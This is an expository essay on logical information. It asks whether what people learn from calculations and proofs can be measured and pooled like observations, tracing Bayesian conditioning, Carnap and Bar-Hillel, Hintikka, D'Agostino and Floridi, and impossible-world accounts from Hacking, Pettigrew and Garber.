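# Logical information: can the results of reasoning be shared and pooled like data?

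## What it would mean for reasoning to supply information

Logical information is what an agent learns about a subject by reasoning or computing, or from someone else who has done so, without a new observation of it. An accountant supplies it by adding up a company's books and announcing a loss, as does a mathematician by announcing a theorem. The standard theory of rational belief cannot account for what listeners learn from these announcements, since it assumes that everyone already sees everything that follows from what they know. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have tried to say what a listener gains, and whether a listener can combine many announcements the way a scientist combines measurements.

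Suppose two economists have the same database of growth rates for many economies and a hundred other variables describing each one. One of them spends years searching for the thirteen variables that together best account for growth, then tells her colleague which they are. He already had all her data, and she has measured nothing new, so what has she given him?

He would certainly have needed a lot of computation to find this out alone. Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues calculated in *Fact-Free Learning* (2005) that there are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to pick 13 variables out of 100, and that a computer trying ten million of them a second would need more than 22 years. They also proved that the general problem of deciding whether some set of k variables can reach a given level of fit is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly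 in every case. So the colleague can run a single regression to confirm that the thirteen variables fit as well as she says, but unless he does the full search, he has to take it on trust that they fit better than every other thirteen.

The same thing happens in ordinary conversation. In a dialogue invented by Aragones and colleagues, Ann thinks Russia might start a war with a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She suggests England and the United States in 1812, but he rules out colonial wars. She can't think of any others and becomes less worried. (The example dates from 2005 and depends on counting Russia as a democracy.) Ann already knew about all the wars but had never sorted them by type of government.

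### Credences and how observations change them

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms relative to a stated set of possibilities. This means that no credence is negative, the credences in the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. One common argument for coherence uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone with credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. These credences make 75 dollars an acceptable price for a bet that pays 100 if the statement is true, and 30 dollars an acceptable price for a bet that pays 100 if it is false. Anyone who buys both bets spends 105 dollars and collects exactly 100, whether or not the statement is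 true.

Conditioning is the rule for learning. An agent who learns a statement E sets the probability of every possibility in which E is false to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. In symbols, P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight provides an example, with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 that the theory is true and the light bends, 0.2 that the theory is false and the light bends anyway, and 0.6 that the theory is false and the light goes straight. When astronomers report that the light bends, the 0.6 goes to zero, the other two grow by a factor of 2.5, and credence in the theory rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

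Several pieces of evidence are easier to combine using odds. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The tutorial *Bayes rule odds form* uses the example of a murder with two suspects, Professor Plum and Miss Scarlet. Before any evidence, the odds that the killer is Plum rather than Scarlet are 1:2. If Plum is the killer, there is a 60% chance that he used a lead pipe. If Scarlet is, the chance is 6%. The killer did use a lead pipe, so the likelihood ratio is 10, and the odds that it was Plum rise to 10:2, or 5:1.

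Suppose a hypothesis has odds of 1:1 and two reports favour it, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3. The reports are independent if, once we fix whether the hypothesis is true, the first doesn't change the probability of the second. In that case the odds rise to 12:1, a credence of about 0.92. But suppose the second reporter merely read the first report and passed it on. Once we have the first report, the second is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, whatever it would have been on its own, and the two reports together raise the odds only to 4:1, a credence of 0.8.

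Going to 12:1 in that situation is double counting, which means treating two reports as independent evidence when they rest on the same observation or reasoning. This mistake is easy to make even when nobody has copied anybody. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* describes an exercise in which participants judged whether two people were romantically involved from two outings, a museum trip and a visit to a workplace, and multiplied by 1/12 for each. Two friends who go to one place together are more likely than a random pair to go to another together, so the combined factor of 1/144 was far too strong.

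### Logical omniscience

Coherence also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent is certain of every logical truth and sees every consequence of its beliefs. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the credence in it is the sum of the credences in all the possibilities, which is 1. And if A implies B, then B is true wherever A is, so the credence in B can't be lower than the credence in A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding this is, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

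This leaves the economist's 22 years of computing with no value to her colleague. He knows the table, so he gives credence 1 to it and to everything that follows from it, including which thirteen variables fit best. The usual measure of a statement's information, for someone who gave it probability p, is −log₂ p bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, one of ten equally likely digits carries about 3.3, and a statement with probability 1 carries 0. Conditioning on such a statement also leaves his credences unchanged, because the rule divides by 1 and excludes no possibilities. On the view that van Benthem and Martinez (2007) call information as range, an agent has more information when fewer possibilities remain open, and the economist's announcement rules out none.

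Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, pose this as a decision problem. Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Anyone in Watson's place would look. Yet standard decision theory assigns Watson credence 1 in the solution from the start, so he gains nothing by looking, and the tiny effort involved makes it a mistake. Elga and Rayo accept that someone might hold that a perfectly rational Watson would already know the answer. But they think even that person should grant that looking is the smart thing to do for a man of Watson's actual abilities, and the standard theory cannot yield that verdict.

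Elga and Rayo argue that we cannot weaken the theory by requiring only that an agent respect obvious implications. Suppose each sentence in a chain obviously implies the next. If credence never falls at any single step, it cannot fall between the first sentence and the last. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps to an unobvious conclusion, so a single set of credences that respects every obvious step also respects every implication that a chain of such steps can establish.

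### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues separate two ways of being unsure what a computer will output when one knows the program it runs. Perhaps the input depends on a coin toss that one didn't see. No amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed, and one has to go and look. Or perhaps the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and one hasn't done the computation. Here nothing is missing except work. Not having seen the coin is empirical uncertainty, which observation of the world removes. Not having worked out the digit is logical uncertainty: uncertainty about what follows from known facts, or about what a known computation will output. (Remote digits of pi have been the stock example since the statistician Leonard Savage used one in 1967.)

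Logical uncertainty also arises outside mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent might know the laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe and still be unsure of almost everything that happens there. Most practical questions involve both logical and empirical uncertainty. An engineer who doubts that a bridge is safe may be unsure both how strong the steel is and what the known equations imply about the load.

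Logical uncertainty doesn't always look like a failing. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to test the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a logical truth, so coherence requires the student to have credence 1 in it before starting the table. But surely, Pettigrew says, the student may start out unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. He adds that seeing a goat and completing a truth table are different processes with the same sort of effect, since each rules out something the learner had left open.

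The definition of logical information excludes only new observations of the subject matter. When the economist speaks, her colleague hears her, which gives him empirical evidence about her, and he may well wonder whether she made a mistake or is lying. But he has made no new observation of growth or of the economies in the table. Similarly, someone reading a result off a pocket calculator has to look at a physical display, but what they learn from it is a fact of arithmetic.

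If limited reasoners could hold probabilities on such facts, we could measure what they learn, as the 2009 essay *Be logically informative* proposed. Someone who gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10 gets about 3.3 bits from hearing that the digit is a 7, while the omniscient agent gets none. But measuring the information in one message is easier than combining several messages, and it doesn't guarantee that the listener can combine them.

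### Five properties that let people pool observations

Observations have five properties that make them safe to share when agents update on them by conditioning. The question is which of these properties still hold for results of reasoning.

An agent can condition on an observation because the observation was uncertain beforehand and each hypothesis gives it some probability, which yields a likelihood ratio. It is less clear how to condition on a calculation. The result is the same whichever hypothesis about the world is true, and a ratio other than 1 requires some credence in an impossible result. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* shows what can go wrong. An agent gives credence 0.5 to each parity of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and considers a bet on it. One of the parities is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, including that the bet will pay a billion dollars, so half a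 billion looks like a fair price. Demski and Garrabrant note that ordinary evidence is also harder to use, because someone who hasn't worked out what a hypothesis predicts doesn't know how much credit to give it when the observation comes in.

The order in which observations arrive doesn't affect the final credence. A likelihood ratio of 4 followed by one of 3 gives the same combined ratio, 12:1, as 3 followed by 4. Two laboratories that start from the same credences and exchange the same results will therefore end up with the same credences, even if the results reach them in different orders. Reasoning also happens in sequence, with a lemma proved before the theorem that rests on it, and a limited reasoner has to hold some credence at every stage. Whether the order of reasoning affects the final credence depends on the theory.

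Your current credence in a hypothesis should equal the average credence you expect to have after an observation, weighted by the probability of each result. Suppose a test comes up positive 80% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and your credence in H is 0.5. A positive result raises it to 0.8 and a negative one lowers it to 0.2. Each result has probability 0.5, so the average is 0.5. In general, P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E), which follows from splitting H into the cases with and without E. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a breach of this rule with the witch trials described by the confessor Friedrich Spee. If the accused fled, the judges took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her there. If either action would have made them more confident of her guilt, they should already have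 been more confident before the trial began.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) takes this equality as a starting point for probability theory, on the ground that merely contemplating possible outcomes adds no new information and so should not change credences. The principle applies once the rival accounts of the world are "completely specified" and have their prior probabilities. But a limited reasoner may have to calculate what an account predicts, and that calculation can change its credences. One might still ask that the change not be predictable, since an agent who expects another hour's thought to raise its credence, on average, seems to have reason to raise it now.

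If the listener can tell that a report is a copy, its likelihood ratio is 1, as in the 4:1 case, and it adds nothing. With observations, asking who measured what and when often helps to identify copies. Shared sources are harder to detect with calculations, because two people who work separately may still rely on the same lemma or the same faulty software. Suppose the odds on a yes-or-no question start at 1:1 and each of two people gets such calculations right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, two matching answers give odds of 81:1 in favor of that answer. If both ran the same program and all the errors come from the program, the second answer adds nothing and the odds stay at 9:1. It is also odd to call the second calculation new evidence about the answer, since a flawless first calculation would have settled it.

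Finally, a listener can allow for a biased choice of what to report. Suppose a reporter runs the same 80/20 test twice, where one positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, and announces a positive if she gets at least one. The chance of an announcement is 96% if H is true and 36% if it is false, so the announcement has a ratio of about 2.7. If she runs the test ten times, the chances are nearly 100% and about 89%, and the ratio falls to 1.12. Her silence is evidence too, with a ratio of 1/16 after two runs. The listener needs to know only her rule for choosing and the number of runs. The rule is harder to write down for someone who announces theorems, because the listener would need credences about which other theorems she could have proved and left out, and what she could have proved is also partly a question of logic.

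## Whether a deduction tells anyone anything new, from 1934 on

In a 1934 logic textbook, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described the paradox of inference. If the premises of an argument don't contain its conclusion, the argument isn't valid, but if they do, the conclusion gives us nothing new. It seems to follow that "inferences cannot be both valid and useful" (quoted in D'Agostino 2017).

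Hardly anyone accepts this, since mathematics is full of arguments that are both. But people disagree about where the paradox goes wrong, often because they disagree about the word "contain". In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel gave the example of someone who knows that a figure is a right triangle and deduces that it is a triangle. The conclusion repeats part of the premise, and Hempel thought that every deduction works this way. On his view, Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing beyond the postulates of geometry, though it may be psychologically new to someone who hadn't noticed that they imply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier blamed our notation. He thought that with a suitable one, we could tell whether one statement follows from others just by looking at them.

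D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, find neither answer satisfactory and quote an objection from Michael Dummett. If accepting the premises already meant recognizing the conclusion, anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would know all its theorems, and mathematicians would only have to write them down.

### Measuring a sentence by what it rules out

Whether a conclusion adds information depends on how one measures information. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) proposed two measures of what a sentence asserts. Claude Shannon had deliberately left meaning out of his theory of communication, published four years earlier, which dealt with how rare a message is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, which records only whether each one is male or female and young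 or old. That makes four possibilities for each inhabitant and 64 for the community. The content of a sentence is the set of possibilities it excludes. "The first inhabitant is a young man and the second is a young woman" leaves 4 of the 64 open and excludes the other 60.

To turn content into an amount, we give each possibility a weight, so that the weights sum to 1, and write m(s) for the total weight of the possibilities in which the sentence s is true. The two measures are then

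cont(s) = 1 − m(s) and inf(s) = −log₂ m(s).

With equal weights, the sentence about the young man and the young woman has m = 4/64. Its cont is about 0.94 and its inf is 4 bits, one for each of the four facts it reports. Carnap and Bar-Hillel introduced inf because, in a series of unrelated yes-or-no facts, each fact adds less to cont than the one before. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, though all are equally hard to predict. Each adds 1 bit to inf.

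Now suppose a receiver is told "p" and "if p then q", where p and q are simple sentences. There are four possible combinations of truth values for p and q, and we can again give them equal weights.

| What the receiver has been told | Cases left open | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| if p then q | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| both of these | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| both of these, and then q | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
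| p and not p | 0 of 4 | 1 | infinite |

The premises leave only the case in which p and q are both true. Announcing q excludes nothing further, so it adds 0 bits, although it would have given 1 bit to someone who hadn't heard the premises. It would still add 0 bits if the cases were weighted unequally, because q is true in every case that the premises leave open.

The table also shows that the amounts in bits don't always add up. "If p then q" carries 0.42 bits alone but a full bit for someone who already has p, because it then halves the number of open cases. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give a more extreme example with 64 possible kinds of thing. One message narrows the kinds down to 32, another to a different 32, and the two sets have only one kind in common. Each message carries 1 bit alone, but together they carry 6. So how much a message adds depends on what the receiver already has, even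 when no hard reasoning is involved.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew that their measures assigned zero information to mathematical truths, and gave "17 × 19 = 323" as an example. They said their theory described an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, and compared it to the physics of ideal gases, which is useful although no real gas is ideal. They also allowed that a multiplication might tell some people a great deal in another sense of "information". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), they called this other sense psychological information. The distinction is reasonable, but it left them without a theory of real receivers. Physicists can correct the ideal gas law for real gases, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel offered no correction for a receiver who can't do the multiplication.

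The last row of the table is also odd, since a contradiction excludes every case and so has the highest content of all. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this because they held that content has nothing to do with truth, and they remarked that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Luciano Floridi later proposed that only true statements should count as information, and his measure gives both contradictions and logical truths a score of zero.

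Mares, in *Logic and Information* (2024), rejects that restriction. He describes driving past two signs on a New Zealand highway, one giving the speed limit as 50 kilometres an hour and the other as 70. On his view, the driver has information from both signs, even though they can't both be right, and one reason to study information with logic is to learn how to remove the false part. This requires a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Otherwise, the driver could infer any speed limit.

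### Possibilities that are only apparent

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the zero in the fourth row a "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problem of induction was the scandal of philosophy. If deduction gives no new information, he asked, what is the point of logic and mathematics? His answer starts from the fact that we can't always tell which possibilities a sentence excludes just by reading it. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he says that some of the possibilities a sentence seems to leave open are merely apparent, and that we need logical inference to discard them.

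Hintikka worked in first-order logic, which has words for "everyone" and "someone" and for relations between individuals. Suppose the only relation is one person admiring another. We can describe a world of such people at increasing depth, where depth is the number of people a description considers in relation to one another.

At depth 1 we look at people one at a time, and each person either admires themselves or doesn't. A description specifies which of these two sorts of people exist, so there are four descriptions if we count the empty world.

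At depth 2 we also describe each person by the people around them. A second person may or may not admire the first, be admired by the first, or admire themselves, so there are eight sorts of second person. Any combination of the eight may exist, which gives 256 combinations. The first person may or may not admire themselves, which doubles the count to 512 sorts of people. A description of the world lists which of the 512 sorts exist, so there are 2⁵¹² descriptions, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

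Hintikka called these descriptions constituents. He proved that every first-order sentence is equivalent to a list of them joined by "or", just as a sentence about p and q is equivalent to a list of rows in a truth table. The thesis *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form* shows that the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent, whereas every row of a truth table describes a possibility.

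For example, a description might include one person whom everyone admires and another who admires nobody. Either could exist without the other, but they can't both exist, because the second would have to admire the first while admiring nobody. We notice the contradiction only when we consider the two people together.

A mechanical test finds some impossible descriptions by checking whether their parts fit together. A description that passes may still be impossible. To find out, we can replace it with all the more detailed descriptions at the next depth that agree with it, and test those. If they all fail, the original was impossible; otherwise, we go a level deeper. Every impossible description fails at some depth, but no general method can tell us in advance how deep we have to go. Such a method would let us decide whether any given first-order sentence is a logical truth, and Alonzo Church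 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

This gives two ways to measure the information in a sentence. Surface information, at a given depth, spreads the weights over all the descriptions that pass the test at that depth, including impossible ones not yet exposed. Depth information gives weight only to consistent descriptions. In an invented example, a premise leaves open four equally weighted descriptions, and the conclusion is true in only three. If the argument is valid, the fourth must be impossible, although it passed the test. Hearing the conclusion reduces the open descriptions from four to three, a gain of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, of surface information. The gain in depth information is zero, because the fourth description never had any weight. A listener who distrusted the announcement could make the same gain alone by working at greater depth until the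 fourth description failed the test.

Hintikka also explained what the reasoner contributes. D'Agostino and Larese note in *A depth-bounded approach to classical first-order logic* (2023) that he called some of these arguments synthetic because they can reach the conclusion only by introducing new individuals, much as a geometer draws an extra line in a figure.

He argued for surface information partly on practical grounds. We want a measure of information so that we can review what we know, and in general nobody can calculate depth information. D'Agostino and Floridi quote his view that "measures of information which are not effectively calculable are well-nigh absurd". But surface information is little more practical. It is calculable in principle, but a single relation at depth 2 already gives 10¹⁵⁴ descriptions to sort through.

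### Zero again for arguments with "and", "or" and "not"

Sequoiah-Grayson made a more damaging objection in *The Scandal of Deduction* (2008). Apparent possibilities arise only where a sentence relates individuals to one another. Propositional logic, which deals only with whole sentences joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", has no hidden impossible cases, so its surface and depth information are the same. The same holds for arguments that mention only properties, such as "all Greeks are human and all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal". Hintikka's measure gives all these arguments zero, however long they are. Sequoiah-Grayson agreed with Hintikka that there was a scandal, but thought that this attempt to remove it had failed and that the next should start from the meaning of sentences instead of their form.

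Hintikka's reason for the zero was that a truth table can settle any question in propositional logic mechanically, which seems to leave nothing to discover. But a truth table has a row for every combination of truth values. With 60 simple sentences it has about 10¹⁸ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need 36 years. Programs can avoid most of this work in many cases, but no known method is quick in all of them. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that testing for propositional logical truth is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a large family of other problems that seem equally difficult.

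D'Agostino and Floridi therefore apply Hintikka's objection to his own account. They argue that if a measure nobody can compute even in principle is absurd, so is one nobody can compute in practice. *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction* (Panahy, 2023) presents the disagreement as a choice of standard. Hintikka took theorems to be informative in logics that no algorithm can decide, while D'Agostino and Floridi look at how efficiently algorithms can decide a logic.

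Their standard seems better for a listener. The economist's colleague also knew an algorithm that would have found the thirteen variables, but it would have taken 22 years to run.

### Counting how deeply suppositions nest

D'Agostino and Floridi also explain why some propositional arguments are harder than others. Suppose a parcel went by road or by rail. If it went by road, it passed through Lyon, and if it went by rail, it passed through Lyon. Obviously it passed through Lyon, but we can't apply either conditional directly because we don't know which way it went. We have to suppose that it went by road and conclude that it passed through Lyon, then suppose that it didn't go by road, infer that it went by rail, and reach the same conclusion. This argument uses statements that we have no information to support. D'Agostino and Floridi call such statements virtual information, after the virtual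 particles of physics, which appear briefly and vanish.

They compare this to moving a triangle onto its mirror image. Creatures confined to a flat surface can't do this, because the triangle starts and ends on the surface but has to leave it to turn over. Similarly, we hold the premises and the conclusion about the parcel, but not the suppositions in between.

The simplest arguments need no suppositions and have depth 0. They use only rules that take us from information we hold to other information we then hold. If we have "p or q" and "not p", we get q. If we have "if p then q" and p, we get q, and if we have "if p then q" and "not q", we get "not p". Cohen and Nagel's problem has its simplest solution at depth 0. D'Agostino and Floridi accept that a conclusion of depth 0 gives no new information, but deny that this is true of all conclusions.

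A conclusion follows at depth k if it follows at depth k − 1 both when we suppose some simple sentence true and when we suppose the same sentence false. A proof may do this any number of times in succession, since only nesting adds depth. The parcel argument has depth 1. It becomes harder if we replace the premises with four conditionals: if the parcel went by road and at night, it passed through Lyon, and likewise for road and not night, night and not road, and neither. Supposing that it went by road is then not enough to conclude that it passed through Lyon. We must also suppose in turn that it travelled at night and that it didn't, so the argument has depth 2.

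At any fixed depth k, a computer can test whether a conclusion follows in time that grows at most in proportion to n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the length of the argument. For an argument of a thousand symbols, n²ᵏ⁺² is a million at depth 0, 10¹² at depth 1 and 10¹⁸ at depth 2. Each increase in depth admits more arguments, and together the depths cover all of classical propositional logic, because supposing a value for every simple sentence amounts to writing out the truth table.

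Unlike ordinary logic, the logic at depth 0 has no logical truths. To show that "p or not p" is true without any premises, we have to suppose p and then suppose not p, and at depth 0 we can't suppose anything. So a statement can be true in every possible case even though someone with no information can't derive it at depth 0.

This is an attractive account of why some reasoning is hard, but depth is a questionable measure of what a listener learns. When an accountant adds up a company's books, each digit of the total follows from the entries and the rules of addition, and nobody has to suppose anything. Written out in propositional logic, the calculation might have millions of steps, but its depth would be 0. The same is true of any calculation that runs from known inputs to an output, including the one for the 87,653rd digit of pi. These results are uninformative by D'Agostino and Floridi's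 standard, though they are among the clearest cases of people learning from someone else's work. The standard suits the economist's result better. Ruling out every other set of thirteen variables without listing them all would require supposing that one variable belongs to the set, then another, and so on, and these suppositions would probably nest deeply. Depth seems to measure how much search an argument requires, but a long calculation can be worth hearing about even if it requires no search.

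D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, argues that the approach makes Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver a limit that real reasoners can approach as their computing resources grow. D'Agostino and Larese have since extended it to first-order logic, where Hintikka's theory began. They propose it as a replacement for that theory, which they find has conceptual and technical difficulties. Mares also draws informally on the theory of proof complexity to describe how people learn through logical derivations.

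### Where the gain lies

A valid conclusion is true in every real possibility that its premises leave open, so it can't help anyone tell which possibility is the actual one. These accounts all treat the gain from deduction as something other than new information about the world, but they differ on what it is.

Hempel held that a deduction changes the reasoner, who notices something they had missed. This is true but not very helpful, because it doesn't distinguish overlooking an obvious consequence from failing to prove a hard theorem. For Hintikka, the change is in our descriptions. We find that a description we had taken seriously describes nothing, and anyone using the same language at the same depth would also have listed it as a possibility.

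Another possibility is that the gain lies in how we write things down. van Benthem and Martinez call this information as code, in contrast to information as range, and illustrate it with a three-by-three number puzzle of the Sudoku type. The starting digits already determine the solution, so filling in the grid never narrows the range of solutions, but each new grid displays more of the solution than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes reasoning as moving information from implicit to explicit storage. Mares would count some of this storage as part of a person's own state of information, since it can include notebooks and email calendars as well as memory. On that view, writing a result where a colleague can find it changes the colleague's state of information even before they read it. But code is a very fine measure, because it also changes when someone copies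 out a sentence with its clauses in a different order, which no one would call a discovery.

D'Agostino and Floridi hold that whether a deduction tells someone anything new depends on both the argument and the person. An argument's depth depends only on its premises and conclusion, so it is the same for everybody, but people differ in how deep they can go. A dispatcher who can handle one supposition at a time already has the conclusion that the parcel passed through Lyon, while one who can't handle any learns it from being told. This explains why a conclusion is new to one person and not to another more fully than saying that some people happen to notice things and others don't.

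Depth, however, doesn't measure an amount of information. If someone announces two conclusions, each of depth 3, a listener can't use the theory to work out how much information they carry together, whether one makes the other easier to reach, or how far either should change the listener's credence in a third, unsettled statement. Hintikka's weights can behave like probabilities, so in principle they could be used to answer such questions, but only where his measure isn't zero and only by someone who can survey all the descriptions. To get credences that respond to theorems more generally, other philosophers have counted impossible worlds among the possibilities a reasoner leaves open, and computer scientists have measured information by what an observer with limited computing power can extract from a message.

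## Learning a theorem as ruling out possibilities, 1967 to 2026

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out an awkward consequence of the theory of probability he had helped to build. To follow the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than they could win. Savage thought this wasteful and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that trying to do this would lead to paradox. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate his question as how to represent uncertainty "so that you may learn from mere thinking and/or ...".

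The difficulty arises because the digit is the same in every possibility that logic allows. One solution is to add possibilities that logic excludes but the bettor hasn't yet ruled out. Someone who learns a theorem can then condition on it as they would on an observation.

### Worlds that a person hasn't ruled out

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed this in the same year. He reconsidered the betting argument for coherence, which counts credences as irrational if they would lead someone to accept bets that together lose money in every possible world. Suppose your credence that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even is 0.5, so you would pay 50 dollars for a bet that pays 100 if it is. If the digit is odd, you lose 50 dollars in every logically possible world. But you would also lose 50 dollars by betting on heads when a coin had already landed tails out of your sight, and nobody would call that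 irrational. Hacking suggested that the bets show you to be irrational only if they lose money in every world that is personally possible for you, meaning every world you can't yet rule out. Until you compute the digit, these include logically impossible worlds in which it is even.

Pettigrew, who extended Hacking's theory in 2020, argues for this choice of worlds on the ground that being rational means doing the best you can with limited resources. The worlds that matter are therefore the ones you haven't managed to exclude, whether by looking, reasoning or any other means. He considers stricter standards and rejects them. If a choice were irrational whenever another option would have turned out better in the actual world, every losing bet would be irrational. It is also too strict to call a choice irrational whenever another option is better in every metaphysically possible world, that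 is, in every way things could really have been. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there is no such world in which Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture wasn't. Yet someone who had never heard that Carmichael changed his name might reasonably bet on that combination. Pettigrew thinks that limiting the list to logically possible worlds is too strict for the same reason.

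The choice of worlds also affects an argument for coherence that uses accuracy instead of bets. We can score a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. In every logically possible world, a credence of 0.9 in a complicated logical truth scores 0.01 and a credence of 1 scores 0, so if only those worlds count, you should move to 1. But if you haven't ruled out a world where the statement is false, a credence of 1 scores 1 there and a credence of 0.9 scores 0.81. Neither credence is then better in every world you haven't ruled out, so 0.9 is permissible.

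Pettigrew shows how the ordinary rules of probability apply again as a person does more logical work. For example, someone might have credences in just three sentences, A, B and C, where C is a formula that happens to mean "A or B".

| What the person has worked out | Combinations of truth values still open | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | nothing: each credence can be any number from 0 to 1 |
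| C means "A or B" | 4 | the credence in C is at least as high as those in A and in B, and no higher than their sum |
| also, A and B can't both be true | 3 | the credence in C equals the credence in A plus the credence in B |

At the first stage, the person may be more confident of A than of "A or B". This sounds absurd only because we can see what C means.

Pettigrew takes no position on what an impossible world is, because his theory only requires each world to make each sentence in which the person has a credence either true or false. A row in a truth table meets this requirement.

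### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Possibilities like these also helped with a problem in the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that conditioning on such old evidence cannot raise scientists' credence in a theory, because their credence in the evidence is already 1. The problem also affects famous arguments by Copernicus and Newton, who relied on old observations.

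In 1983 Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that scientists gain confidence in such cases by learning that the theory entails the evidence. This allows for cases where old evidence adds nothing, since a scientist who designs a theory specifically to yield a known result learns nothing from the fact that it does. Garber set aside the separate question of why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence today, when everyone in the field has long known about the entailment. He thought we could answer it by asking how much the evidence would have helped if we hadn't already known it.

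Garber wanted "H entails E" to have a credence between 0 and 1, so he gave up the idea of a single language in which a perfect scientific robot could express everything. He thought of probability theory instead as a pocket calculator, into which we enter only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. We enter "H entails E" as a single unit alongside H and E, and ignore its internal structure. The possible worlds are then the combinations of truth values for these units, and coherence doesn't fix the credence in the entailment. To make the unit behave like an entailment, Garber required anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" to be certain of E. He proved that, even with this condition, credences in nearly all entailments can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

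Suppose that E is certain and that a scientist divides her credence among the remaining four cases as follows.

| | H entails E | H doesn't entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When she proves the entailment, the second column goes to zero and the first doubles, so her credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.6. She can get the same result using odds. The entailment has probability 0.75 if H is true and 1/3 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25, which takes her odds from 2:3 to 3:2. Although she was already certain of E, proving the entailment raised her credence in H as an observation would.

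But this result depends entirely on the numbers in the table. If we change the first row to 0.1 and 0.3 and the second to 0.4 and 0.2, her credence in H starts at 0.4 again, and proving the entailment lowers it to 0.2. Garber pointed out that an entailment supports H only if the scientist thinks it more likely when H is true than when H is false, and he found it "impossible to specify in any illuminating way" when she should think so. An arbitrary hypothesis in biology is no more likely to entail Kepler's laws if true than if false. Garber therefore showed that old evidence can support a new theory, but not that Einstein ought to have become more confident.

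Branden Fitelson and Stephan Hartmann narrowed this gap in 2015. They replaced entailment with the looser idea that H adequately explains E, and added H's best rival, which may also explain E. They assumed that a scientist is more confident of H if only H explains E than if only the rival does or neither does. They also assumed that if both explain E, she is more confident of H than if only the rival does, and at least as confident as if neither does. Learning that H explains E must then raise her credence in H, because she is at least as confident of H in every case where it explains E as in any case where it doesn't. These comparisons are easier to defend than a table of exact numbers, though they don't determine how far her credence should rise.

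The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that Garber still requires too much logic. A scientist using one of Garber's small vocabularies must be certain of every truth-table tautology she can build from its basic sentences, however long, because these are true in every combination of truth values. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, agree and add that people miss logical consequences because they have limited resources for reasoning in whatever vocabulary they use, not because the vocabulary is small. The objection matters less in the situation Garber had in mind, where a scientist already understands her few sentences and is missing one hard theorem.

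Glymour accepted that what mattered was discovering a connection between theory and evidence. But he thought that credences were irrelevant and that philosophers should study what sort of connection makes evidence support a theory. Garber answered that Glymour's own account of evidence depended on auxiliary assumptions. If these are contrived enough, he argued, almost any evidence supports almost any hypothesis, so we need credences to judge which of these results deserve attention.

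### The statistician's stooge

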